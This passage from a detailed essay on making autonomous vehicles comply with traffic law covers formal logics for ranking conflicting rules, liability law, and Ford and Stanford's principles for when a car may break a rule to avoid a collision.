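Prakken suggests that designers don't need to define such vague terms completely, as long as they choose a policy that stays within the law on any plausible reading. He proposes that government and industry agree on these policies together, perhaps drawing on the guidelines insurers use among themselves. He is less hopeful about learning what the terms mean from court decisions. AI-and-law researchers have written programs that argue from precedents, but these produce arguments for two opposing sides, while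 a car needs one reliable answer, and Dutch case law is too sparse and inconsistent to provide it.

A cautious policy works well when a rule prohibits only one thing. For example, a car that never uses the hard shoulder will never misuse it. But Article 5 prohibits both causing danger and impeding traffic. Google's cautious cap kept the car well clear of causing danger, but in doing so made it impede traffic.

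### How Dutch law ranks its rules

Rules that conflict are less of a problem than they might seem, because Dutch law contains its own instructions for ranking them. Prakken lists these:

| Conflict | Which one prevails |
|---|---|
| An authorised official's instruction and a sign or rule | The instruction (Article 84) |
| A traffic sign and a general rule | The sign (Article 63) |
| A temporary sign and a permanent one | The temporary sign (Article 63a) |
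| Two different speed limits | The lower limit (Article 63b) |
| A traffic light and a sign about giving way | The light (Article 64) |
| The Act and the Regulations | The Act, as the higher law (*lex superior*) |
| A specific rule and a general one | The specific rule (*lex specialis*) |

The traffic regulations in Staatsblad (1966), the Dutch official gazette, already put instructions above signs and signs above rules of conduct. The principle that specific rules override general ones works well because the people who drafted the 1990 Regulations deliberately separated general rules from exceptions. Drivers give way to traffic from the right, for example, but everyone gives way to trams.

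The list does not resolve every conflict between rules. Drivers who reverse, turn or change lanes must give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary rules of priority. No statutory principle resolved this conflict, and the Dutch Supreme Court settled it only in 2002, when it ruled that the duty on these drivers comes first. A programmer working only from the legislation would have missed that ruling. The ranking also depends on who gives an instruction. According to an explanatory note in Staatsblad (1996), school crossing guards counted as people who may direct traffic, but only by showing a stop sign. A car therefore has to recognise the person and the gesture, and determine whether that person has the authority to make it.

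### A police officer at a junction

One of Prakken's examples shows why ordinary logic works badly for ranked rules. Article 14 forbids drivers to block a junction, and Article 82 requires them to follow the instructions of authorised officials. If an officer orders a car to stop on a junction, the car must stop and must not stop. Most logics of obligation treat that as a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including any other obligation.

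Defeasible deontic logic avoids this. It combines defeasible rules with "deontic" symbols, which mark duties and permissions: $O$ for what someone must do, $F$ for what is off limits and $P$ for what someone may do. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues describe it in a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). A programmer supplies facts, strict rules that nothing can defeat ("a motorbike is a vehicle"), defeasible rules, and a list of which rules are superior to which. The junction needs two defeasible rules and one ranking:

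$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{14}&: \text{car is on a junction} \Rightarrow F(\text{stop}) \\
r_{82}&: \text{official orders a stop} \Rightarrow O(\text{stop}) \\
&\quad r_{82} > r_{14}
\end{aligned}
$$

The double arrow means "normally, if this, then that", and the last line encodes Article 84. To derive a conclusion, the software looks for a supporting rule whose conditions the facts meet. It then collects every rule for the opposite conclusion whose conditions are also met. The conclusion follows only if each opposing rule is overridden by a superior supporting rule.

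Suppose the car is on the junction and there is no officer. Only $r_{14}$ applies, so the car must not stop. Now an officer orders it to stop, and both rules apply. Rule $r_{82}$ supports $O(\text{stop})$, and the only rule opposing it, $r_{14}$, is inferior, so the car must stop. The conclusion $F(\text{stop})$ fails because $r_{82}$ opposes it and no rule supporting $F(\text{stop})$ beats $r_{82}$. If the programmer had forgotten the ranking, neither conclusion would follow and the logic would give no answer, which is at least better than giving two contradictory ones.

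A slightly harder case goes beyond Prakken's example. A lorry is close behind the car and cannot brake in time, so stopping would cause a crash. The programmer adds Article 5:

$$r_{5}: \text{stopping causes danger} \Rightarrow F(\text{stop})$$

The principle that higher law prevails does not settle the conflict between Article 5, which is in the Act, and Article 82, which is in the Regulations. Article 82 spells out the duty to obey officials, which is also in the Act, as Article 12, and the principle cannot rank two articles of the same statute. If the programmer leaves $r_5$ and $r_{82}$ unranked, the software can derive neither a duty to stop nor a ban on stopping, so the planner gets no guidance. Any sensible driver would keep moving, and a court would almost certainly approve, but for the software to reach the same decision, someone has to write $r_5 > r_{82}$ before the car reaches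 the junction.

The derivation also depends on accurate facts. If the car's perception software does not register that the person in the road is a police officer giving an order, $r_{82}$ never applies, and the logic leads to the wrong answer even though every step is valid. This may be what happened to the Waymo car at the traffic break on Interstate 280.

When one duty defeats another in this logic, the defeated duty no longer applies. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, make this an axiom of their own system for AV designers, so that when two obligations conflict and one is preferred, the other is cancelled. This fits the police officer example, since a driver who stops on the officer's order has done nothing wrong. It fits norm trade-offs less well, because a car that crosses a solid line to pass a parked van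 should still cross as briefly as it can and keep well away from the bend ahead, and those requirements come from the defeated norm.

### Three routes to compliance

A car does not have to carry out such derivations while it drives. Prakken compares three ways to make it behave lawfully. In regimentation, the designers build the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, for example by checking its software against a model of the law before release. This works only as far as they can foresee the situations the car will meet. In the reasoning approach, the car itself derives what the law requires of it, moment by moment. In training, it learns lawful behaviour from a large number of examples, and engineers test the result without proving anything about it. (The results of training driving models on norms come later.)

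He argues that all three need a formal specification of the law. The reasoning approach obviously does, and the other two do because engineers must know which behaviour counts as correct in each check or test. They cannot determine this from a single article, because whether a manoeuvre is lawful depends on how all the relevant rules rank against each other. Developers at the time tested their cars against "playbooks" of scenarios, and the legal scholars Leenes and Lucivero had warned that the law implicit in a playbook might be incomplete without anyone noticing. A formal version would also let legislators look for conflicts that no principle resolves, like the one between Articles 5 and 12.

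For regimentation and training, Prakken proposes converting the rankings into explicit exceptions. The rule about keeping right becomes "keep right, unless there is a motorway traffic jam or an official directs otherwise", with any other exceptions added. An engineer who wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a jam can link that feature to one rule that contains everything relevant.

Lawyers could judge a hundred test scenarios, but not the millions of simulated runs that developers use. Westhofen and colleagues make the same point in another paper in the collection by Borges and colleagues. A formal specification therefore seems justified, though it need not cover rules that the car will never meet within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work.

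Whichever route designers take, Prakken wants a rule-guided car rather than a rule-governed one, which would treat every legal rule as a hard constraint. A rule-guided car would work out what the law requires and then consider it together with social conventions, the purpose of the trip and common sense. His examples are speeding slightly in a line of cars that are all doing so, and changing lanes illegally to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. He does not say how much weight the law should have relative to these other considerations.

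An early program shows what can go wrong if the weighing is crude. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, consider a truck unloading furniture on a street with a continuous line. Their software makes the car cross the line if it has stopped behind the truck, the other lane is clear, and its "driver emotion" has changed from relaxed to nervous, meaning it has waited long enough. They listed the illegal moves by hand, so the software cannot determine why a move is illegal or whether an exception covers it. A second rule sends the car along the sidewalk when that is the only way round but, unlike the first, does not require the way to be clear. A planner that may break rules to save time needs something like Article 5 ranked above those rules.

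Rule-guided driving has also become legally riskier in the Netherlands since Prakken wrote. He found that Dutch traffic rules hardly ever refer to a driver's state of mind, which made them suitable for machines. A law published in Staatsblad (2019) then added Article 5a, which bans deliberately breaking the traffic rules to a serious degree where this may endanger lives. Slight speeding in a queue would hardly qualify. But a planner that assigns a numerical penalty to a violation and then commits it looks more deliberate than most human drivers do, and its log would prove that it chose the violation.

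### Queensland and Germany

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested defeasible deontic logic on the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Rule 140 forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. They encode this as an unconditional ban, a permission with two conditions, and a ranking that places the permission above the ban. Rule 141, on overtaking to the left of a vehicle, becomes one ban and seven permissions that can defeat it.

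This handles the exceptions neatly, but the logic treats "can safely overtake" as a single condition that is either true or false. Something outside the logic has to determine which, so the team built a compliance checker that compares measurements with numerical thresholds. They asked ordinary drivers and experts to judge 40 simulated manoeuvres, 16 of them clearly legal or illegal and 24 close to a threshold. People agreed with the checker 84% of the time on the clear cases and 59% on the borderline ones.

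Bhuiyan and colleagues reasonably take the second figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. It also means that the thresholds are the designers' choice, and that human judgment gives little reason to prefer them to somewhat different ones. Agreement of 84% on the clear cases is respectable, but the remaining 16% shows that people can disagree with a formal reading of the law even when the values are far from the thresholds.

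German researchers have mostly used temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. The symbol $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "at some point", and a range of seconds can limit either. A rule that gives a driver three seconds to restore a safe gap after another car cuts in would look like this:

$$\Box\,(\text{another car cuts in} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}\ \text{the gap is safe})$$

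In 2020 Maierhofer and colleagues wrote German motorway rules in a temporal logic with time limits, and in 2022 they did the same for intersections. Software can check formulas in this logic against a recorded drive, or a planner can use them to reject trajectories. Defeasible deontic logic, as Bhuiyan and colleagues use it, would need an extra condition for every delay a rule specifies. Before 2020, a German team had put overtaking rules into Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

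Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center give the clearest account of how much of traffic law can be formalized. Working with a carmaker, a software company and a law firm, they found over 160 rules in the German road traffic regulations that matter on motorways and formalized 111 of them, 62% of those completely. The rules used more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 could not be fully defined, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts, but these terms left the other 38% of the rules incomplete.

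German law says that the distance to the vehicle ahead must "generally" be large enough to stop behind it, even if it brakes suddenly. Nobody can list every exception that "generally" allows, but some are certain, such as vehicles in a convoy, to which the rule does not apply in the same way. The team therefore wrote the rule twice. Under the first version, a car has definitely complied if it kept enough distance from every vehicle ahead, leaving aside convoys. Under the second, a car has definitely violated the rule if it was too close, was not in a convoy, and was travelling faster than 10 metres per second. Neither version covers a car that follows too closely at 5 metres per second, as cars do when a queue starts moving.

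This represents the law more faithfully than a single threshold does, because it marks the cases where the law requires judgment and leaves them undecided. A court or test engineer can accept undecided cases, but a planner has to choose some distance. It can at least try to keep to trajectories that definitely comply.

### Logical English and language models

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) puts the junction rules of the UK Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog. Prolog is a programming language made of facts and if-then rules. A lawyer can read the Logical English version without learning logic, and the same text can apply to human drivers and to machines.

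Unlike most, their simulation also judges violations after they happen. A simulated camera records a potential violation when a vehicle enters a junction on red. A second program then checks whether the law permitted the vehicle to go. It labels the violation "mitigated" if so, as with an ambulance, and "punishable" if not, as with an ordinary car. The system therefore keeps a record of the overridden norm, which Yu and Lu's system does not. But the only mitigating factor in the example is the type of vehicle. Sartor and colleagues mention a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency, but the program cannot assess such a claim, and they do not discuss excuses such as an understandable mistake. They assume correct sensor readings and leave a fuller treatment of priorities and open texture for later.

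All these projects needed experts to translate the law by hand. In 2026, two teams tried using large language models instead. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) used 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. GPT-4.1, by now an old model, first identified who must do what and under which conditions, then described the scene in words, and finally wrote Prolog. It translated 15 rules correctly this way, compared with 12 when it translated them directly from examples. With only 20 rules, a difference of three is weak evidence that the stages help.

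The mistakes matter less than the questions a correct translation leaves open. Newer models would probably get more of the 20 right. But one rule says that a driver may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", and a car could not determine from even a faithful translation whether a parked delivery van is an exceptional case. The model tended to turn vague terms into conditions such as "safe distance" with no number attached. It also turned "stop until the light turns green" into a ban with no end, since Prolog has no built-in notion of time, and it did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority. Zin and colleagues suggest adding a defeasible logic on top to rank conflicting rules.

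*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), on Chinese traffic law, deals with the step before translation, finding the rules that apply. Language models often retrieve irrelevant provisions or miss relevant ones. The paper reports that tying the search to a structured description of the traffic scene improved the matching of laws to scenes by 29.1% across 5,897 scenarios. Accuracy rose by 36.9% for the resulting duties and 38.2% for the bans. The team also ran a compliance monitor in a car in real time on the road. This approach could remove much of the manual labour, one of the main drawbacks of Prakken's proposal, but such a monitor still depends on how its makers interpret the law's vague terms.

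### Force majeure and the perfect driver

Dutch liability law accepts very few excuses from drivers. Under Article 185 of the Act, the owner of a motor vehicle must pay for the harm it does to a pedestrian or cyclist, whether or not the driver broke a traffic rule. The owner does not have to pay if they can prove force majeure, which roughly means that the accident was beyond the driver's control.

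Prakken reviews the force majeure defences that owners have tried. A technical defect does not qualify, and unusual weather generally does not either. A mistake by the pedestrian or cyclist counts only if the driver was blameless and the mistake was so improbable that no driver needed to allow for it. Courts have found it quite probable that people will cross the road suddenly, fail to give way or cycle without lights. If the victim is under 14, the defence requires that the child acted with a recklessness close to intent. Rutten and Oskam (2016), in *Overmacht in het verkeer; een zeldzaamheid of toch niet?*, suggest that older children who run across just in front of traffic as a dare might meet this test. A small child who runs out without looking would not.

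The victim's own mistakes can still reduce the payment. Under the Dutch insurers' guide *Spoorboekje artikel 185 WVW* (Verbond van Verzekeraars, 2013), a victim aged 14 or over gets at least half of the damages, unless the victim acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent. Collisions between two motor vehicles fall under general liability law, but Prakken finds that there, too, only a "perfect driver" escapes liability entirely.

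For an AV, the rule about technical defects is the harshest. If perception software mistakes a solid line for a dashed one, a court could well treat the error as a defect, which would rule out the AV's most obvious excuse. Dutch courts also almost never find force majeure if the driver saw the victim or should have. A car with lidar can detect an unlit cyclist whom a person would miss, so "should have seen" may come to cover more cases. A planner should therefore do everything reasonable to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, and slow down near bus stops, crossings and anything that blocks its view.

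Article 185 determines who pays compensation, so it doesn't imply that Dutch law blames the driver for nearly every such crash. Its rationale is that cars are dangerous and that people who use them accept the risk, so an owner can owe compensation even if nobody drove badly. Criminal courts separately consider whether breaking a rule was right or excusable, partly through the defence of necessity.

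A Dutch case shows how an excuse for a human driver can work differently for a machine. A driver at night swerved into the left lane to avoid a roe deer and crashed into another car. The Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to choose a real risk of serious harm to himself. This reason would not apply to an empty robotaxi, which has no driver to protect. It would apply differently to a robotaxi carrying passengers, because the software would be shifting risk from its customers to a stranger.

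### Whether law and ethics ask the same of a car

Prakken claims that for AVs the legal and ethical requirements "almost completely coincide". He argues that traffic ethics must come from the values that traffic law serves, namely safe and efficient traffic. Dutch law also allows drivers to break its rules for ethical reasons, when the violation is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. For example, a driver taking a wounded person to hospital may carefully go through a red light. Prakken concludes that engineers should spend less time on trolley problems and more on careful, anticipatory driving, because Dutch courts hardly ever see such dilemmas and mostly ask whether the driver could have avoided the situation.

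A British experiment seems at first to contradict him. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, translated the UK Highway Code into 313 Prolog rules and labelled each action "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it. They compared two simulated cars, one that followed all the advice and one they called "morally bankrupt", which followed only the musts and otherwise drove as fast as it could. The second car stopped at red lights and overtook safely, but it stayed in the overtaking lane afterwards and turned right across oncoming traffic without leaving room. They describe its driving as strictly legal but inconsiderate.

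However, their own program also lists consideration for others and driving with care among the musts. The car violated these duties because nobody had specified what they meant in practice. So the experiment supports Prakken to some extent. Once the vague duties are counted, the law requires most of what ethics requires, but it does so through words like "considerate", whose meaning depends on ethical and customary standards. Knowing that the law and ethics agree therefore doesn't help an engineer work out how much room to leave an oncoming car.

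The claim also has trouble accounting for how risk is shared. Two driving styles could produce equally few injuries and equally short trips, with one putting most of the remaining risk on cyclists and the other on the car's occupants. Judged only by total safety and efficiency, the two would rate equally. Goodall's worry that more cyclists might die even as total deaths fall is an ethical objection of this kind. Dutch law protects pedestrians and cyclists through Article 185, but mainly by compensating them after a crash.

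Prakken's own examples of rule-guided driving are harder to reconcile with his claim. He describes speeding with the flow, or passing a stopped vehicle where the markings forbid it, as illegal but socially acceptable. If these acts are also ethically fine, law and ethics diverge on ordinary streets every day. He could answer that ethics permits such acts without requiring them, so a car that obeys the law does nothing wrong. This answer works for speeding, but less well behind a parked delivery van, where obeying the solid line holds up other people. Article 5 might then help, because it bans impeding traffic and overrides the Regulations, but only if a court accepts that delay alone can justify crossing a solid line. The German decisions that Zin and colleagues collected suggest that courts can be strict. One of them holds that a driver may not cross the line to pass a car waiting to turn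 left. The van may be a different case, though, because it could block the lane for much longer than the minute or so that the car needs to turn.

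## Ford and Stanford's principles for when a car may break a traffic rule

Prakken would let a car break the law for a good enough reason, but he does not settle which reasons qualify. Ford needed an answer because its corporate policy is to always follow the law, and its engineers wanted to know whether that policy applies to automated driving. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) presents the principles that people at Ford developed with Gerdes at Stanford. Under these principles, a car should obey every explicit traffic rule unless breaking one is the only way to avoid a collision, and even then it must not endanger anyone else.

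### Driving as a social contract

D'Amato and colleagues treat driving as a social contract. Everyone on the road accepts some risk and in return can expect others to take reasonable care and follow known rules. Traffic codes contain only part of this contract. The rest is in court decisions and jury instructions, which matter because the codes leave many words open to interpretation. For example, the Uniform Vehicle Code, the model on which American states base their codes, tells drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable" and to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance from the vehicle ahead.

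Courts sometimes define such words precisely enough to program. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court held that a driver may prudently leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. But few traffic violations ever reach an appeals court, and each ruling binds only its own state.

The contract also includes the duty of care. Under California's jury instructions, drivers must keep a lookout, control their speed and movement, and swerve as well as brake if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. D'Amato and colleagues hold that the contract already contains the ethics of driving, because legislators and judges have refined it over a century. In their view, a car that keeps to it has met all its ethical obligations and need not also minimise the total harm in a crash.

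They turn this into four principles. The first, which they number 0, is that the car owes a strict duty of care to each road user and may not breach the duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Principle 1 allows the car to set a traffic rule aside if it meets four conditions:

- Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision.
- The car cannot avoid the collision while obeying the rules.
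- The car predicts that following the rule would lead to greater harm.
- Breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to another road user.

In all other situations, Principle 2A requires the car to follow explicit rules exactly. Under Principle 2B, when a rule calls for judgment, the car should choose manoeuvres that help it or other people get where they are going, as long as the risk is reasonable.

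Whether a car may cross a solid line to pass the parked delivery van depends on the wording of the local code. Some codes prohibit crossing into the oncoming lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues would let a car treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go round it when that is reasonably safe. If the code has no such exception, Principle 2A applies, and the car has to wait even if the street is empty, because no crash is imminent. They accept this result. A developer who thinks a rule hinders traffic without making it safer should raise it with regulators.

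### Three envelopes around the car

To make the principles usable by a planner, D'Amato and colleagues define three nested regions around the car. Their sizes change with speed, weather, road surface and the type of road user.

The ride comfort envelope is the outermost. If another vehicle comes inside it, the car may have to brake or steer in a way that passengers dislike. The duty of care envelope lies inside that and marks the smallest distance to another person or object that still counts as reasonable care. Engineers derive it from how hard the car can brake and steer, what other people can reasonably be expected to do, and the traffic code. The collision envelope is the innermost and consists of the car's surface plus a small buffer for sensor error.

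A cyclist who wobbles into the duty of care envelope does not give the car permission to break a rule. The planner must restore the distance within a reasonable time and stay within the law while doing so. Only a predicted breach of the collision envelope counts as an imminent collision. The planner then works down a list and stops at the first option it can carry out:

1. Avoid the collision, keep the proper distance from everyone and obey the code.
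2. Give up the proper distance from the person or object in the way, but keep it from everyone else and obey the code.
3. Break the code, still keeping the proper distance from everyone else, and return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the trajectory.
4. Brake and steer as hard as necessary to lessen the collision, without drawing in anyone else.

The third option requires the trajectory to end lawfully or safely because a planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead. Without this requirement, it could choose a trajectory that seems fine only because the crash would happen in the eleventh second.

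In their main example, a pedestrian suddenly steps onto a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line, then returns to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

The width of the duty of care envelope can decide such a case. Suppose the road user in the oncoming lane is a cyclist near the far kerb, and swerving would leave 1.2 metres between the bicycle and the car. The car may swerve if the envelope is one metre, but if it is 1.5 metres, the car has to hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn against making the envelope too large. They note that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the formal interpretation of the duty of care in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), uses a considerably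 longer following distance than the law requires, because its designers wanted to guarantee that no collision occurs. But they give no figures of their own, and an engineer has to choose in advance a number for what drivers used to judge "reasonable" on the spot.

### Florida's necessity defence at a junction

Principle 1 is based on the necessity defence. A defendant who uses it admits breaking the law but argues they had no reasonable alternative. In *People v. Morris*, a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody must "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida's standard jury instructions divide the defence into six elements.

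D'Amato and colleagues ask whether a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid a side impact at an intersection, and some invented numbers show how the elements would apply. An AV approaches a junction on green at the 40 mph limit, or 17.9 metres per second, when a truck runs the red light from the side. The front of the car is 15 metres from the truck's path, and the truck will arrive in 1.2 seconds. The path is 2.5 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, so the car must travel 22.5 metres to get clear. At a steady speed it covers only 21.5 metres, and the truck hits its tail. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 20 metres and leaves the car in front of the truck. Accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, it covers

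$$17.9 \times 1.2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 1.2^2 \approx 23.6 \text{ metres}$$

and escapes by about a metre, at 48 mph.

| Florida's element | The car at the junction |
|---|---|
| The defendant reasonably believed in a danger that the defendant did not intentionally cause | The car's log shows the truck approaching too fast to stop |
| The danger threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else | A truck that hits the side of a car can kill a passenger |
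| The harm was real, imminent and impending | The crash was 1.2 seconds away |
| The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid the danger except by breaking the law | Braking and keeping a steady speed both end in a crash |
| The defendant broke the law out of necessity, to avoid the danger | The car sped up only to get clear, then slowed down |
| The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused | The car exceeded the limit by 8 mph for a few seconds on a clear road |

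This is a strong defence, but it depends on small differences in timing. If the truck had needed 1.3 seconds instead of 1.2, the car could have got clear without speeding. No perception software is reliably that exact. The law reduces this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief, though a court would have to decide whose belief counts, most likely that of the company that wrote the software. An empty robotaxi would have a weaker case, because the only person in danger would be the truck driver, who would be fairly safe in the truck.

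The first element causes the most trouble for a machine. D'Amato and colleagues take it to mean that a defendant who created the danger may lose the defence. A car would be in that position if it had itself run the red light because its software mistook red for green. They argue that the car should still break a traffic rule to prevent an injury it is about to cause, even if a court later finds the car at fault for the whole situation.

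This seems right, because the planner can no longer undo its mistake at the light, and the people in both vehicles face the same risk whoever made the mistake. The element is meant to stop people from creating an emergency and then benefiting from it, and a court can apply it afterwards to the company. Florida's wording excludes only dangers that the defendant caused intentionally, so a misread light might not defeat the defence there. The drawback of the separation is that a car that habitually follows too closely will often have to swerve over a line, and each swerve will look justified in isolation. Investigators would need to examine the seconds before each violation to find the fault.

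### From adjustable costs to strict obedience

Gerdes used to think differently about traffic law. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, he and Thornton proposed three ranked rules modelled on Asimov's laws of robotics. First, a car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Second, it should not hit another vehicle unless following the first rule requires it. Third, it should not hit any other object unless following the first two requires it. They considered adding obedience to traffic law as a fourth rule but doubted it belonged, since people treat traffic laws more as guidelines. For example, drivers roll through stop signs and pass left-turning cars on the shoulder. Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely.

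They therefore suggested constraints for collisions and costs for traffic rules. Engineers can soften a constraint with a "slack variable", a number that measures how far the car breaks it:

$$\text{minimise } J + W s \quad \text{subject to} \quad d \le s,\; s \ge 0$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary cost function, $d$ is how far the car goes over the line, $s$ is the slack, and $W$ is the penalty on each unit of slack. With a very large $W$, the car crosses the line only when it has no other option, while a moderate $W$ also lets it cross to save time. In their simulations, a car with soft constraints and suitable weights no longer got stuck behind an obstacle. It passed on the left in a passing zone, or used the shoulder where the other lane was too hazardous.

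By 2022 Gerdes had effectively given up the moderate values of $W$. He explains in the Stanford HAI interview that AVs should be accountable to people, and that obeying traffic law is the mechanism for this. If each company sets its own $W$, each company decides how much a law matters. D'Amato and colleagues add that when legislators change a rule, a fleet that obeys the code will change its driving, while human drivers may not. These are good reasons not to let companies set $W$, but weaker reasons against having any $W$ at all, because a regulator could set one.

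An expert group that advised the European Commission took a position between the two. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) call traffic rules "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves". When a rule gets in the way of safety, they say, policymakers can change it, the car can hand the decision to a human, or the car can break the rule if it can explain why. If the car breaks the rule, the courts then decide whether safety justified it. Comfort and efficiency do not count as justifications.

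The group's example is a car that mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. No collision is imminent, so the Ford principles would forbid this wherever the traffic code explicitly forbids it, while the European advice could allow it. The two largely agree about the car behind the delivery van, because delay is a matter of efficiency. Leaving the decision to a human requires that the person have enough time and information to decide responsibly. A remote agent's wrong answer to a Waymo car in Austin shows why this condition matters.

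Bonnefon and colleagues leave open whether a machine can explain such a choice, and ask researchers to test it. The Ford design has an advantage here over a planner that adds up weighted penalties, which can only record that one total was lower than another. The Ford planner works down a fixed list, so it can record which options it tried and why each one failed. This is roughly what a court needs for the fourth element of the necessity defence.

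### Driving slightly over the limit

Strict obedience differs most from human driving when it comes to speed. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* describes a prototype from the car-parts maker Delphi that obeyed every traffic law from San Francisco to New York, even where this held up traffic, and drew rude gestures from other drivers. Alain Kornhauser, who runs Princeton's transportation program, says in the article that driving laws come with a "wink". He says everyone knows that 64 mph is fine where the posted limit is 55, and asks why the limit isn't posted as 64.

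In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) reviewed what companies, police forces and others told the Law Commission of England and Wales about letting automated vehicles (AVs) exceed the speed limit. Supporters said that a car that keeps up with traffic gives other drivers less reason to overtake dangerously. They also said that exceeding the limit briefly would let a car finish overtaking quickly or slow gently where the limit drops, and some proposed a maximum of five or ten seconds. Opponents replied that tolerances exist because old speedometers were inaccurate and people lose concentration, and that a car that measures its speed continuously has neither problem. They also feared that any tolerance would become the real limit. Nobody wanted AVs to go far above the limit.

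The opponents of speeding have the better case for ordinary driving. A car at 64 mph carries about 35% more kinetic energy than one at 55 and saves about three minutes on a 20-mile trip. Keeping up with traffic has some safety benefit, since differences in speed are dangerous too, but an AV can mostly deal with this by staying out of the fast lane. Gerdes adds that other people's speeding gives neither an AV nor a company that says it follows the law any legal basis for speeding. The custom of speeding slightly also depends on police overlooking small violations they see, whereas an AV's log records all of them. Reed and colleagues wonder whether prosecutors would then have to bring a charge for each one.

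This is not an argument against following customs in general. Customs such as letting someone merge, or taking turns when the traffic lights have failed, cover situations that the law leaves open, and a car that ignored them would drive worse. The custom of slight speeding, however, contradicts a law that already settles how fast a car may go. A large fleet also affects the speeding custom, because thousands of cars that keep to 55 make it more normal for everyone else to do so.

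### When any collision counts as harm

The third condition of Principle 1 requires the car to compare harms. D'Amato and colleagues simplify this by defining harm as a collision, however severe, so the planner only has to predict whether the car will hit something. They do this because no car can reliably predict injuries several seconds ahead. A car that tried might aim for a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is more likely to survive, and this would punish people for wearing helmets.

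Ford's definition of harm is too coarse because it treats all collisions as equal. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a line and scraping an empty parked car. Any sensible driver would scrape the parked car. But both outcomes are collisions, so under Ford's definition, following the rule does not lead to greater harm. D'Amato and colleagues also write that an AV will not intentionally create one collision to resolve another. Gerdes's earlier rules handle this case better because they rank pedestrians above vehicles and vehicles above other objects. To apply that ranking, a car only needs to classify what is in front of it, without estimating anyone's injuries.

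A tap on the bumper at walking pace is also a collision, so a car that ran a red light to avoid one could meet all four conditions. But it would probably not satisfy the second element of Florida's necessity defence, which requires a threat of significant harm to a person. The principles would then permit a violation that the defence does not cover, even though Ford and Stanford derived them from it.

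### New laws and old arguments

D'Amato and colleagues conclude that developers can implement their principles "with no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". Governments have still passed new laws, including Germany in 2017 and 2021. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that some passages of the German rules require hazard-free operation, which taken literally would ban AVs because some risk always remains. Other passages require only that an AV not significantly endanger people beyond the risk typical of local traffic. These laws mainly govern which vehicles may operate, so they do not refute the narrower claim that existing American law can guide a car in an emergency. The claim is doubtful for everyday driving because, under the principles, developers go back to regulators when a rule works badly.

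Reed and colleagues go much further, arguing that current traffic rules do not suit AVs and that special rules for AVs would not be enough. They want governments instead to define "ethical goal functions", formulas that score a car's behaviour by what the public values, and to revise them over time. In effect, elected legislators would set $W$. That would answer Gerdes's worry about accountability, but Reed and colleagues concede that nobody has yet supplied such a function, and it is hard to imagine a parliament voting on how heavily the function should penalise a metre over a solid line.

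The claim about philosophy is the weaker of the two. Florida's sixth element is that the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused, so its wording could excuse a driver who puts a cyclist at slight risk to save a pedestrian's life. Principle 0, the strictest rule, forbids this, so D'Amato and colleagues did not take it from the necessity defence. They added it because they think rights come before good outcomes, and they cite a 1985 article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in support. Yet in that article Thomson also held that a bystander may turn the trolley towards the one person, since turning it need not violate anyone's rights. This raises the question of whether a swerving car is more like the bystander at the switch or like someone who pushes a man off a bridge, which is the sort of question D'Amato and colleagues hoped to avoid.

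Gerdes defends the rule by saying that the car resolves the conflict with the person who created it. This is a fair reason if a driver has run a red light, but a poor one if the person in the way is a small child or if the AV's own error caused the emergency, which the principles' definition of an imminent hazard allows. A better argument is that the rule makes AVs more predictable, because people who are not yet involved can rely on staying that way.

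The principles also give little guidance on risk to passengers. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether an AV should expose its occupants to a small risk to spare others an equal or greater one. The principles seem to permit a swerve onto a rough verge that will probably harm no one, since no collision is predicted, but they set no limit on how much risk the passengers should bear.

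### Britain's careful and competent driver

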